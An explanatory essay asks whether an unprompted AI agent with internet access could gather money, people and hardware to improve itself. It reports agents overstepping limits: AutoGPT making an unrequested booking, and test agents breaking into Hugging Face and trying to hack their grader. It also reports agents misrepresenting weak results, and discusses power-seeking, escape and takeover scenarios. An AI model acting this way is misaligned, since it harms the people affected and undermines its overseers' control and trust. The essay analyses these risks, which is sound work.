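# Could an AI agent that acts without prompts and has internet access gather resources and build infrastructure to improve itself?

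## What the question asks, and how AI came to act without prompts and use the internet

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions, carries them out with software tools, sees the results and continues. The question is whether such a program, running without prompts and with internet access, could gather money, people and machines and use them to make itself more capable. Early chatbots did nothing until somebody typed a message, and they could not reach the internet. Some people held that a capable AI lacked only internet access and the ability to act without prompts. Others reply that an agent with both would still fail at most of the later steps, or that the question is about the wrong actor, since people are already building the infrastructure for AI themselves.

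Suppose someone starts an agent on a rented computer and gives it a few hundred dollars to spend. It finds small programming jobs online, does them and collects the fees. It uses the fees to rent more computers and run more copies of itself, which take on more jobs. It registers a company, hires staff by email, and pays contractors to put up a building and fill it with specialised chips. It then uses those chips to train a better model than the one it started with, switches to that model and repeats the process. People have done each of these things, but it is unclear whether an AI system could do all of them in sequence without people doing the hard parts for it or stopping it.

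### From a chatbot to an agent

The language model behind a chatbot is a file of numbers, called weights, which training has adjusted until the model predicts text well. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private, while the makers of open-weight models let anyone download theirs. Running a model takes computing power, or compute, and training a new one takes far more. Compute is usually measured in specialised chips, hours of their use or number of operations.

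When a person types a message, the chatbot's software sends the model a prompt made up of that message, the earlier conversation and some standing instructions. The model computes a likely next fragment of text, adds it to the end, and repeats this until the answer is complete. The computation then stops until the next message arrives, and the model retains nothing of the exchange except what the software stores and sends back to it. A chatbot of this kind can explain the steps for opening a bank account but can't carry them out.

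A scaffold, which is ordinary software around the model, turns it into an agent by giving it memory, tools and a loop to run in. A tool is a small program that the model can call by writing a request in a set format, for instance to search the web, run a command or send an email. The programmer Simon Willison, who collects definitions of "agent", settled on "LLMs [large language models] calling tools in a loop to achieve a goal" (Willison, 2025).

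The loop starts with a trigger, normally a person's message. The scaffold gathers the information the model needs (instructions, a list of available tools, notes from earlier sessions) and sends it as one prompt. The model replies with either plain text or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the scaffold runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model for another reply. The loop ends when the model replies without requesting a tool.

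Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, gives an example in which a person tells the model to fix the failing tests in a file of code. The model runs the tests, and three fail. It reads two files, edits one of them and runs the tests again, and they pass. It then reports that it has finished. The model completes three rounds of action from one human message, and on a bigger job it can chain dozens of tool calls.

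OpenClaw's *agent loop*, from the documentation of a free agent program, describes much the same sequence and adds a last stage, in which the scaffold saves the record so that the next run can continue from it. The model's weights do not change at any stage. Whatever an agent learns in a week of work is stored as text that the scaffold feeds back to the model, so an agent can improve its notes, or even its scaffold, and still run on the same model.

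Developers can let an agent use some tools freely, block others, and require approval for the rest. They can also cap the number of rounds or the money spent. Anthropic applies neither cap by default but advises setting a budget. When the rules block a tool, the model receives a rejection message and typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed.

### A timer in place of a person

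In the loop described so far, a person supplies the first message, but software can supply it instead with very little engineering. OpenClaw's documentation describes a feature called the heartbeat. Every 30 minutes, or at another interval the owner picks, the scaffold wakes the agent by sending it a stored prompt "verbatim as the user message". The prompt instructs the model to read a checklist, follow it strictly, and answer with a fixed code word if nothing needs attention. The program drops that answer, so the owner sees nothing. A sample checklist includes a quick look through the inbox for anything urgent and, in the daytime, a light check-in with the owner. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* documents the same feature in another agent program, Hermes, which sends the stored prompt "as a normal user turn" once the session is idle and the interval is up. OpenClaw can also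 wake the agent in response to an event, such as a background task finishing.

"Without prompts" is a loose description, because the model still gets a prompt every time it acts. A timer sends the prompt, which a person wrote, perhaps months before. Unprompted action is better understood as action that no one has just requested.

How far that can go depends on the settings. If the checklist file is missing, the heartbeat still runs and, in OpenClaw's words, "the model decides what to do". The checklist is also an ordinary file that the agent can edit, so an owner can add a standing instruction to replace the list whenever it is out of date. The agent then writes part of its own future instructions, though within a system that someone else built and can switch off with one setting. Each heartbeat also costs money, because it is a full run of the model and companies charge by the token, or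 word fragment. A heartbeat can take in around 100,000 tokens with the whole conversation attached, or between 2,000 and 5,000 if it starts a fresh session each time.

### From ChatGPT to Dots and Muse

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It had no tools, it answered from what it had learned in training, and every exchange began with a person's question. In 2023 OpenAI gave it web search. The World Economic Forum's *ChatGPT’s web search and the path to AI agents*, from October of that year, explained that a user could ask for a search or ChatGPT could start one itself when a question seemed to need recent facts. The article treated search as part of a broader move towards tool use and described Code Interpreter, which let ChatGPT write and run programs, as already a kind of agent.

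By then AutoGPT, a hobbyist's program, had gone further. Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a video game company, published it on 30 March 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the model it ran on. A user typed in a role and a goal, with up to five sub-goals. The program had GPT-4 split the goal into tasks, work through them with a web browser and files, and write its own next prompts. In The New Atlantis' *Why I Fired My AI Agent*, computer science student Clayton O'Dell described asking it to find a highly rated restaurant in Lyon with a table for two the following Friday. AutoGPT drew up a to-do list, changed search engines when the first gave poor results, and then used his email address to reserve a table, which he had never asked it to do. A couple of hours of use cost him less than 20 cents. He deleted everything after reading the developers' warning that one mode might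 "run forever or carry out actions you would not usually authorize".

But AutoGPT mostly worked badly. It lost track of what it had done, kept repeating the same subtask, and treated made-up facts as real. Each step also cost money. A user typed in the goal of destroying humanity for a version called ChaosGPT, which then looked up nuclear weapons and posted rude remarks about humankind on Twitter.

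People still sent the first message for another two years. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, Isa Fulford, a member of the team behind it, said in the Sequoia Capital interview *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet* that "every agent task is initiated by the user". She said that in future it should do things for people without being asked.

That future reached the public through another hobby project. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first released what is now OpenClaw in November 2025. He called it Clawdbot in January 2026, renamed it Moltbot after Anthropic complained about its trademark, and settled on OpenClaw three days later. It runs on the owner's own computer, uses an outside model such as Claude, DeepSeek or one of OpenAI's, and takes instructions through messaging apps like Signal and Telegram. Owners gave it access to their email,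 calendars and other accounts, and the heartbeat kept it going between messages. The owners set the tasks, sometimes in very general terms. One student told his agent to explore what it could do and to connect to websites built for agents. He later found that it had made him a profile on a dating site and was screening possible matches, which he hadn't specifically asked for.

Large companies followed in the autumn. Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) quotes Meta as saying that once a person shares a goal, Muse helps to make a plan and then "advances the work on its own", opening a browser, filling out forms and negotiating. Meta intended it for goals ranging from booking travel to setting up a new business. Schenck's *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (2026) reported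 that Muse acts once the user has authorised the job, and that a separate agent, Sentinel, helps to check that it does nothing online that the user hasn't approved.

OpenAI announced a rival product, Dots, three weeks later. Each Dot runs on a separate cloud computer with a browser, and users can link it to any of over 4,000 apps (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). It keeps working after the user closes the chat. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists writing software, scheduling, travel and budgeting among its uses. Users set a Dot's goals and decide what it may do without asking, and OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate check before it acts.

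On 2 December OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers on its cheaper Plus plan. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives examples of what it means by proactive. A Dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, reads the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. It can also help build a website for a side business and then keep looking for customers. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that American Plus users can now make purchases inside ChatGPT, again with their approval, and that Dots can sign in to websites through a password manager. Nearly all of this comes from the companies' own launch material, so it is better evidence of what the products are allowed to do than of how well they do it. But the two original limits were about what AI was allowed to do, and neither now applies to all products on general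 sale.

### Four things the question runs together

Acting unprompted is the easiest of the four, since a timer and a stored sentence are enough. Having aims of one's own is different, and people noticed this early. In April 2023, invicta (2023), a member of an online philosophy forum, complained in *Why INPUT driven AI will never be intelligent* that AI merely reacted to human questions and demands. Another member answered that AutoGPT already prompted itself, and invicta replied that its objectives were still narrow and served people. Both seem right about the AutoGPT of the time. In the Lyon case, the student set the goal and the program chose how to pursue it, including one method the student would not have chosen. Acting on a timer doesn't show whether an agent can develop goals that nobody gave it, which is a harder question.

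An agent can act without prompts and use the internet and still be unable to achieve its goal. In 2023, AutoGPT had a goal, a browser and plenty of freedom to act, but it kept repeating steps without making progress.

The last is freedom from human control, which depends on who holds the accounts, the computer and the off switch. A Dot may spot a bargain unprompted and be able to buy it, but still have to wait for approval. An owner can also lose control without the agent resisting, by granting wide permissions and no longer checking what it does. The World Economic Forum article made a related point about hiring. Judging one résumé is a single decision that a person can check. Picking the best candidates from a stack combines many decisions, and letting the agent choose the criteria adds more. As people hand over larger tasks, they check the agent's work at fewer points.

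The path in the made-up example doesn't require all four. The agent needs no aims of its own if a person types in an aim, as somebody did for ChaosGPT. But it must be able to succeed at every stage, and everyone who could stop it, from its owner to its bank, must agree to what it is doing or fail to notice.

The path has six steps, and an agent could get through some of them and fail at others:

1. Something has to set the agent on gathering resources. That could be a person's instruction, or a goal the agent arrives at because money and computers help with most other aims.
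2. It has to earn more money than it costs to run.
3. It has to set up organisations, or work through existing ones, and get people to follow its directions.
4. It has to obtain the computers it runs on. To make copies of itself that no company can shut off, it also needs the weights, and an agent that calls on a model over the internet doesn't have them.
5. It has to get physical things built, such as data centres, power supplies and chips.
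6. It has to turn the extra hardware into a better model, which then helps to make one that is better still. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement.

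## The case that unprompted action and internet access would be enough

People who think an agent could complete all six steps usually start from how much models already know. Their argument has four premises:

1. The best models already have the knowledge and skill that the path requires.
2. They lack only two things: access to the internet, and the ability to pursue a goal without someone prompting each step.
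3. An AI with both can get money, people's help and hardware.
4. More hardware makes the AI more capable, so it can get more of all three.

If the premises hold, each round of growth earns enough to fund the next, and a program that started on one rented computer could eventually have its own data centres.

The argument depends mostly on its second and third premises. It is a strong claim that models lack only unprompted action and internet access. A model may know how people open bank accounts and still give up when the bank's website rejects its form, in which case it also lacks the ability to recover from setbacks. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, includes both supposedly missing features in his description of powerful AI. It has internet access, and it "does not just passively answer questions" but works for hours, days or weeks on a task.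 But he also requires it to be more skilled than the most capable humans at ordering materials, directing people and everything else a remote worker does. The four-premise argument assumes models already have that practical skill.

The third premise is also incomplete, because an AI that *can* gather resources might never try to. A person could tell it to. A stronger claim is that it would try to gather resources whatever its aim was.

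### Why almost any aim would favour gathering resources

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published 2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", or "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He argued that a system with a goal will try to understand and improve itself, because a better version of itself would achieve more. It will also guard its goal against changes, protect itself from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently. In a talk on the paper, he applied the argument to almost every sufficiently powerful system. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe the drive for resources as an incentive to acquire more computing power and many other resources. They found such arguments intuitively compelling but "primarily philosophical".

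In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom split the idea into two theses. The first is that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goals could be, meaning the things it wants for their own sake. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. An AI could excel at all of these and want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, so we can't infer what it wants from its intelligence alone.

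Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, makes prediction possible again. Some instrumental goals raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Another of his examples is an AI that calculates digits of pi forever. More computers would let it calculate more digits, money would let it rent more computers, and being switched off would stop the calculation. The AI doesn't need to fear death or love money to act on these facts. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" for this reason. He pointed out that we don't say people have a drive to file tax returns, even though filing keeps them out of trouble whatever else they want from life.

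Bostrom limited the part about survival to goals that extend some way into the future, and the same limit seems to apply to the part about resources. When a student asked AutoGPT for a restaurant table in Lyon, the job ended with the reservation, and a second computer would hardly have helped. The argument fits open-ended jobs much better, such as an instruction to make a business grow.

### What the theorems prove

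Several researchers have tried to put instrumental convergence on a mathematical footing. Alexander Turner and colleagues, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), define power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. Their model has a set of states, actions that move the agent from one state to another, and a reward function that gives each state a number. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible over time. Apart from a scaling factor and a correction for the starting state, the power of a state *s* is

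Power(*s*) = average over reward functions *R* of *V*(*s*, *R*)

where *V*(*s*, *R*) is the most reward that an agent starting from *s* could collect under *R*. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) summarises the main result: in a wide class of environments, optimal policies for random reward functions tend to move towards states with high power.

A toy case shows why. Suppose an agent can either let its owner switch it off, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among three others. If each of the four states is given a random reward, the best one is on the "stay on" side 75% of the time, so the optimal policy avoids the off switch for 75% of the random goals. With 99 final states to choose from if it stayed on, the figure would be 99%. The agent avoids the switch because staying on gives it more options, not because it values survival.

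The philosopher David Thorstad thinks people have read too much into such results. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) argued that the leading theorems face five challenges, and in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) extended the criticism to informal arguments. He disputes the claim that AI systems will seek power and disempower humanity in the process. That claim requires a strong version of instrumental convergence, in which the agent pursues power on a scale that threatens everyone. Showing that a bit more money or compute would help with most goals isn't enough to support it. Thorstad concludes that neither the theorems nor the leading informal defences establish the strong version.

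The toy case supports his point. It counts goals drawn at random, whereas developers train models towards particular behaviour, which can include accepting shutdown. It describes a perfect policy, and trained models are far from perfect. It also doesn't cover what the agent would do to anyone who stood in its way. Another critic has argued that the theorems generally don't apply where chance affects the result of an action, or where the agent can undo what it has done. If so, they don't apply to much of what an agent does on the internet.

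In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to ask what a rational agent with randomly selected desires would tend to choose. He found biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires and keeping its options open. But he concluded that the odds of such an agent choosing to enhance its own mind or acquire resources are no better than even, and the path to self-improvement depends on those two choices. One reader objected that none of Gallow's models contains an action that resembles acquiring resources, so they could hardly have revealed a preference for it. The objection looks fair, but it only shows that Gallow hasn't refuted the thesis.

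The best reply to Thorstad, the philosopher Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), concedes part of Thorstad's argument. Tarsney looks for the "important kernel of truth" in instrumental convergence. He defines three strengths of it and several kinds of power, and shows that power of each kind is a convergent goal to some degree. But this often predicts little, because nobody can rank an agent's options by power without knowing what it ultimately wants. For example, a warehouse full of chips gives power to an agent that wants to calculate pi but is a nuisance to one that wants to be left alone. The results predict more when an agent has a real chance of absolute or near-absolute power, since that would help with almost any goal.

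If Tarsney is right, instrumental convergence is a poor guide to what an agent will do when it has only a few hundred dollars and a rented computer, and becomes a better guide once the agent already has a great deal. Something else would have to lead the agent to start gathering resources.

Training might teach an agent to seek power. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* points out that seeking power often leads to useful results, which developers then reward. Punishing the behaviour whenever someone notices it could teach a model to seek power discreetly, or only where nobody is watching closely. Neither this explanation nor the simplest one, that somebody tells the agent to make as much money as possible, relies on the agent having random goals.

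### From the internet to the physical world

An AI that exists only as software needs a way to get physical things built. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described how it might do this in a 2008 book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. In his example, an AI with an internet connection designs very small machines and emails the designs to laboratories that make materials to order. It finds one person it can pay, blackmail or trick into assembling what the laboratories deliver. The resulting crude device takes further instructions and helps build better devices, and the AI then no longer needs the person.

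The first half of the story is ordinary commerce, since businesses turn emails and payments into physical work every day. The second half assumes that the AI can design a working machine of a kind nobody has built, with very little trial and error in a laboratory. An agent that only wanted a data centre could hire contractors and wouldn't need new science, but that would take years rather than days, and many people would see it happening.

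Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes a fictional story about an AI, Sable, that escapes its developer's control, gets money online and works through people who mostly don't know what they are working for. They present this as one of many possible routes. They compare the situation to playing chess against a far stronger program, where a person can be confident of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. This makes their argument hard to refute by disputing a single step, but it also makes the argument depend almost entirely on the AI being much more capable than people.

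### Enough copies of a human-level AI

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that the AI needn't be smarter than people. He imagined a system that could do anything a remote worker could, and asked how many copies its developer could run. He asked only whether the copies could defeat humanity if they turned against it, not why they would.

His numbers came from a report by Ajeya Cotra, then a colleague at Open Philanthropy, that used the human brain as a guide to how much compute such a system might need. Karnofsky assumed that training it takes 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. Spending the same amount of compute on running copies gives:

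- 10³⁰ operations ÷ 10¹⁴ operations per second = 10¹⁶ seconds
- 10¹⁶ seconds ÷ about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds in a year = about 317 million years

The developer could therefore run around 300 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky estimated that this is more than 1,000 times the staff of Google or Intel, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population, which he put at about 5 billion. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware, and could research how to run more copies on their existing hardware.

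The division is correct, but the result depends heavily on its two inputs. Karnofsky assumes that running a copy takes about a tenth of the computing power in the report's central estimate. Using the central estimate for that input alone would cut the total to around 32 million copies. Karnofsky anticipated this objection and argued that using all of the report's central estimates would give more copies than his figure, because they also assume that training takes far more computing power. The system would then arrive later than his date of 2036.

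The ratio appears to be much lower for language models. As a rule of thumb, training one takes about six operations per weight for every token of text, and running it takes about two. The compute used to train a model on 15 trillion tokens, roughly what Meta reported for Llama 3 in 2024, could therefore process about 45 trillion tokens afterwards. A copy producing ten tokens a second would produce about 315 million in a year, so the same compute could run some 140,000 copies for a year. That is closer to the staff of one large technology company than to the staff of a thousand. The estimate is rough. Heavy use of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the developer rewards success, would raise the number of copies by adding to the training compute. Chips also tend to do less useful arithmetic per second when running a model than when training one, which would lower the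 number.

Readers also asked Karnofsky what would happen if a developer that rented its computers had spent 99% of its budget on training. He answered that his estimate requires about twice the resources that training takes, and that investors would probably supply the other half once it was clear that the system worked.

A more important problem for an agent acting alone is that a company owns the hardware in this calculation. People chose to run the copies and can turn them off. Karnofsky thought a large population of AIs would probably find a way around this, for instance by recruiting human allies to rent servers and buy property for them. He thought that even if people ran very few copies, a single AI that got hold of some servers could make money and pay for more. Neither account gives much detail on how the first AI would get from a little hardware to a lot.

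### Autonomous replication and adaptation

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, turned that early stretch of the path into something researchers could measure. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, call the ability autonomous replication and adaptation. An AI system has it to the extent that it can do all of the following without help:

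- earn an income, whether from freelance jobs or from crime online;
- turn what it earns, or anything else it holds, into more compute;
- set up its weights and scaffold on fresh machines, and improve itself;
- notice when a strategy is failing and switch to another.

The definition doesn't require the system to steal its own weights or escape from its developer. METR wanted a threshold that would still be useful if someone had already leaked or stolen the weights. An agent could meet it without being able to leave the company that runs its model. The definition also doesn't require the agent to put up buildings or make chips. Kinniment and colleagues mention training more advanced successors only as something that large numbers of copies might do later.

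Hjalmar Wijk, one of the paper's authors, tried to say more exactly where the threshold lies. He imagined placing a system in a data centre that nobody monitors, with internet access, a copy of its own weights and scaffold, and a modest amount of money. It then has to take five steps:

1. Make more money than it spends on its own upkeep and compute.
2. Use that money to obtain more computing power.
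3. Install its weights and scaffold on new machines and fix whatever goes wrong.
4. Research, experiment and adapt when conditions change, for instance when a website it relied on closes or a bank tightens its checks.
5. String all this together, so that each copy ends up with roughly the resources the first one had.

The fifth step would allow exponential growth. If every copy could pay for one more each month, a single copy would become 4,096 in a year. Wijk thought a system able to capture even a fraction of the outsourcing or cybercrime industry might control billions of dollars.

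But nobody can test growth on that scale in a laboratory, so he made some generous assumptions. A system that can go from one copy to a few counts as able to make many, and it only has to be "plausibly resilient" to people who try to stop it. These are sensible choices for a safety test, which should warn too early rather than too late. They also mean that a system could pass the test and still fail in the real world, where competitors would drive down its earnings and the authorities would try to find it.

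METR's 2023 results weakened the claim that models lacked only internet access and independence. Kinniment and colleagues built four agents, three on versions of GPT-4 and one on Claude, and gave them tools for browsing the web and running code. The agents completed only the easiest of 12 tasks, all of which the researchers considered easier than full replication. They often produced sensible plans and carried out many of the steps, but failed when they ran into difficulties in complex tasks. In one run, an agent that was supposed to research a particular student researched someone else with the same name. The researchers judged the agents "far from capable" of replicating on their own, but warned that this gave little assurance about the next generation of models. Later replication tests have used much stronger models.

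### Amodei's warning

By September 2026, the head of a leading AI company thought that in 6–12 months a swarm of AI agents could be "capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). A botnet is a network of computers that someone controls through malicious software. He thought such a takeover might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that the damage could keep growing if AI became more powerful without the necessary guardrails.

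Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that in July, agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He described the agents as a collective that attacked targets nobody had asked it to attack, sacrificed some of its members for the success of the group, and tried to hack into the system grading it. He conceded that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he worried about a more capable swarm that was just as misaligned, meaning just as far from what its developers intended. He added that similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

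*Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026), an Associated Press article, quotes Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology. He described how an agent might get onto computers outside its developer's control and either pay for them itself or run there without the knowledge of the people paying. Then, he said, "there's no one to turn you off". The agent could spread further by hacking more hardware or by finding money such as Bitcoin.

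Others thought the Hugging Face incident was more ordinary. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, said that the agents had done what their training rewarded and that the security around them was extremely lax. John Thickstun of Cornell University called the idea of a model appearing on one system after another "completely unrealistic", because the best models need massive data centres to run and few places in the world could host them.

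Thickstun's point counts heavily against a model that copies itself from machine to machine, but less against a botnet, because the agents could stay in one data centre and send commands to ordinary computers elsewhere. Whoever runs that data centre could still shut the agents down, although the malicious software they had spread might survive.

Amodei presented his warning as a worry and gave no probability or calculation. The warning also covers only part of the path to self-improvement. Agents that took over other people's computers would still have to use them to produce a better model, and the warning doesn't involve building a data centre or making a chip. In November, he proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The period he named in September runs from March to September 2027.

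## The case that such an agent would fall short on its own

Amodei's warning cannot be tested yet because the period it covers has not begun. But AI agents can already act without prompts and use the internet, which allows an early test of the claim that AI needed nothing else. Doubters make three independent arguments: that agents still lack important abilities, that institutions would hold back even a very able agent, and that better-funded AI has already taken the work a lone agent could earn money from.

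### What else was missing

Since 2023, hobbyists have run agents with some form of both internet access and the ability to act without prompts, and large companies now offer such agents to the public. If capable AI had lacked only those two things, some agent should by now have made substantial progress toward gathering resources and building infrastructure to improve itself. No agent is known to have built itself an industrial base, so something else must have been missing.

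How much this proves depends on how soon we should have expected success. Suppose someone was 50% sure that acting without prompts and having internet access were enough for an agent to build a data centre, and thought an agent could not build one otherwise. If they thought there was a 90% chance that we would have seen one by now if those two things were enough, its absence should cut their confidence to about 9%. If they put that chance at 10%, their confidence should fall only to about 47%. The 10% figure seems fairer, because data centres take years to build and strong models have been running unprompted on ordinary people's computers for only about a year. Most owners also wanted help with email and errands, so few agents were trying to build one. The early steps make a better test, since an agent could do a paid job and rent a second computer within days.

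Such an agent may lack the reliability to complete a long project. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and can't repair its mistakes, would finish a 100-step job about 37% of the time and a 500-step job less than 1% of the time. Real agents would do better because they repair some mistakes, but building a data centre takes far more than 500 steps. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for its own research work. Agents completed 46% of tasks of two to four hours without human help. They completed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a finished model).

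Such an agent may also fall short because it can't learn on the job as a person does. An employee who spends a month dealing with a difficult supplier gets better at it. An agent can only add to its notes, which are fine for recording the supplier's prices but less good for a skill that is hard to put into words.

The best evidence concerns judgement. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Each agent ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in the OpenClaw scaffold and had six days, $3,000 to run the model, further credit for experiments, and access to the open web. The papers' original authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

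The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, giving them overall scores of two and one out of six. The agents understood the questions and proposed directions much like the authors' own, but they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. When automated reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats instead of fixing it. They also ignored explicit rules on paper length and how long to spend exploring.

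Both agents finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent, although they could see the balance and their instructions encouraged them to spend it. They fell far short of the system Omohundro describes, which acquires resources and uses them efficiently. Their failure to change course also matters, because METR's definition of autonomous replication includes noticing when a strategy is failing.

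The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own methods. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold and saw nearly all the same failures. Agents also fell short in a test by the research group Epoch AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether agents could invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Both tests measure research ability, so they are direct evidence about the last step of the path but only weak evidence about earning money or hiring people.

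The usual reply is that these weaknesses are shrinking. METR's agents in 2023 completed only the easiest tasks, whereas agents in 2026 did days of research engineering unaided, and measured time horizons have been growing fast. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the rapid-progress scenario *AI 2027*, makes a similar point about learning. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop, while a teenager learns to drive in a few months. The group attributes the difference to data efficiency, or how much a learner gets from each example, and sees no reason why AI should stay worse at this than people, though its argument is about what is possible and gives no date.

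The group also thinks that absence so far is weak evidence against a danger, citing Covid as an example. In early March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps. "Growthers", who turned out to be right, saw cases rising and expected a pandemic. "Base-raters" answered that most of the world doesn't change very quickly most of the time. The group admits that other scares came to nothing, such as the Halley's Comet scare of 1910, but says that being very uncertain about a danger is no reason to act as if it didn't exist.

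The warning is fair, but the comparison with the virus is loose. The virus was already visibly multiplying when Cowen wrote, whereas the visible growth in AI has been in skill. A growing population of agents that earn enough to cover their own costs would be a much closer match.

### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on the test with the two rejected papers, argue that people and institutions would still set the pace even if AI agents gained the missing abilities. They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, and reject the idea of AI as an agent that determines its own future.

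"AI as Normal Technology" separates what a system can do from its power, which it defines as "the ability to modify one's environment". An agent might know more property law than any solicitor and still be unable to sign a lease. A better model doesn't help if the landlord insists on meeting the tenant.

They expect the large economic and social effects to take decades. Someone has to invent a new method, someone has to turn it into a product, and then people and organisations have to adopt it, and each stage has its own speed limit. In passages that the AI Futures Project quotes, they describe about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit another crime. Most still relied on statistical techniques that are decades old, and safety is a major reason. One tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its maker's own tests, then missed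 two thirds of cases in hospitals.

Narayanan and Kapoor applied the same reasoning to self-improvement in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, in September 2025. They wrote that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. Their example was air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology even though the drawbacks of delaying upgrades are obvious.

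The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026) that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. If intelligence meant the ability to achieve one's goals, he pointed out, Stalin would have been the most intelligent person who ever lived. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, while Britain, which had many people like him, built an empire. Patel expects automated firms to beat their competitors in ordinary commercial ways, and doesn't expect a single AI to outthink everyone.

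One reader replied that an AI could run as thousands of nearly identical copies, which would cooperate far better than people do, and that training could give it a politician's social sense as well as a physicist's understanding. That would solve the problem of getting the copies to work together, but it wouldn't by itself give any of them legal authority, so they would still need somebody who has it.

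July's break-in at Hugging Face looks like a counterexample because nobody had authorised the agents to be there. But some researchers, including Misra, think "rogue" is the wrong word for those agents. Ortutay reported that Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne and member of an OpenAI advisory council on risk, called the episode negligence rather than a super-capable AI going rogue. If they are right, better security and better training rewards would deal with much of the problem. But an agent can still do a lot of damage, or gather a lot of resources, while pursuing exactly the goal it was given.

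The AI Futures Project replies that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious users, while the boldest will set the pace. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to buy anything. Narayanan and Kapoor cite another survey, in which only about 12% of doctors in 2024 asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. The two surveys probably defined use differently. The AI Futures Project adds that AI companies face few barriers to using their own models for research, but concedes that there are more barriers where the work needs robots and refitted factories. The journalist Timothy Lee also has doubts about robots.

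Average adoption matters less for a lone agent than this exchange suggests, because the agent needs only one bank, one landlord and one contractor willing to deal with it, and it can keep asking until it finds them. Caution among businesses is therefore a weak barrier to renting a server or hiring a freelancer. Building a data centre is harder, because the agent can choose the town but will usually find only one grid operator and one planning authority there.

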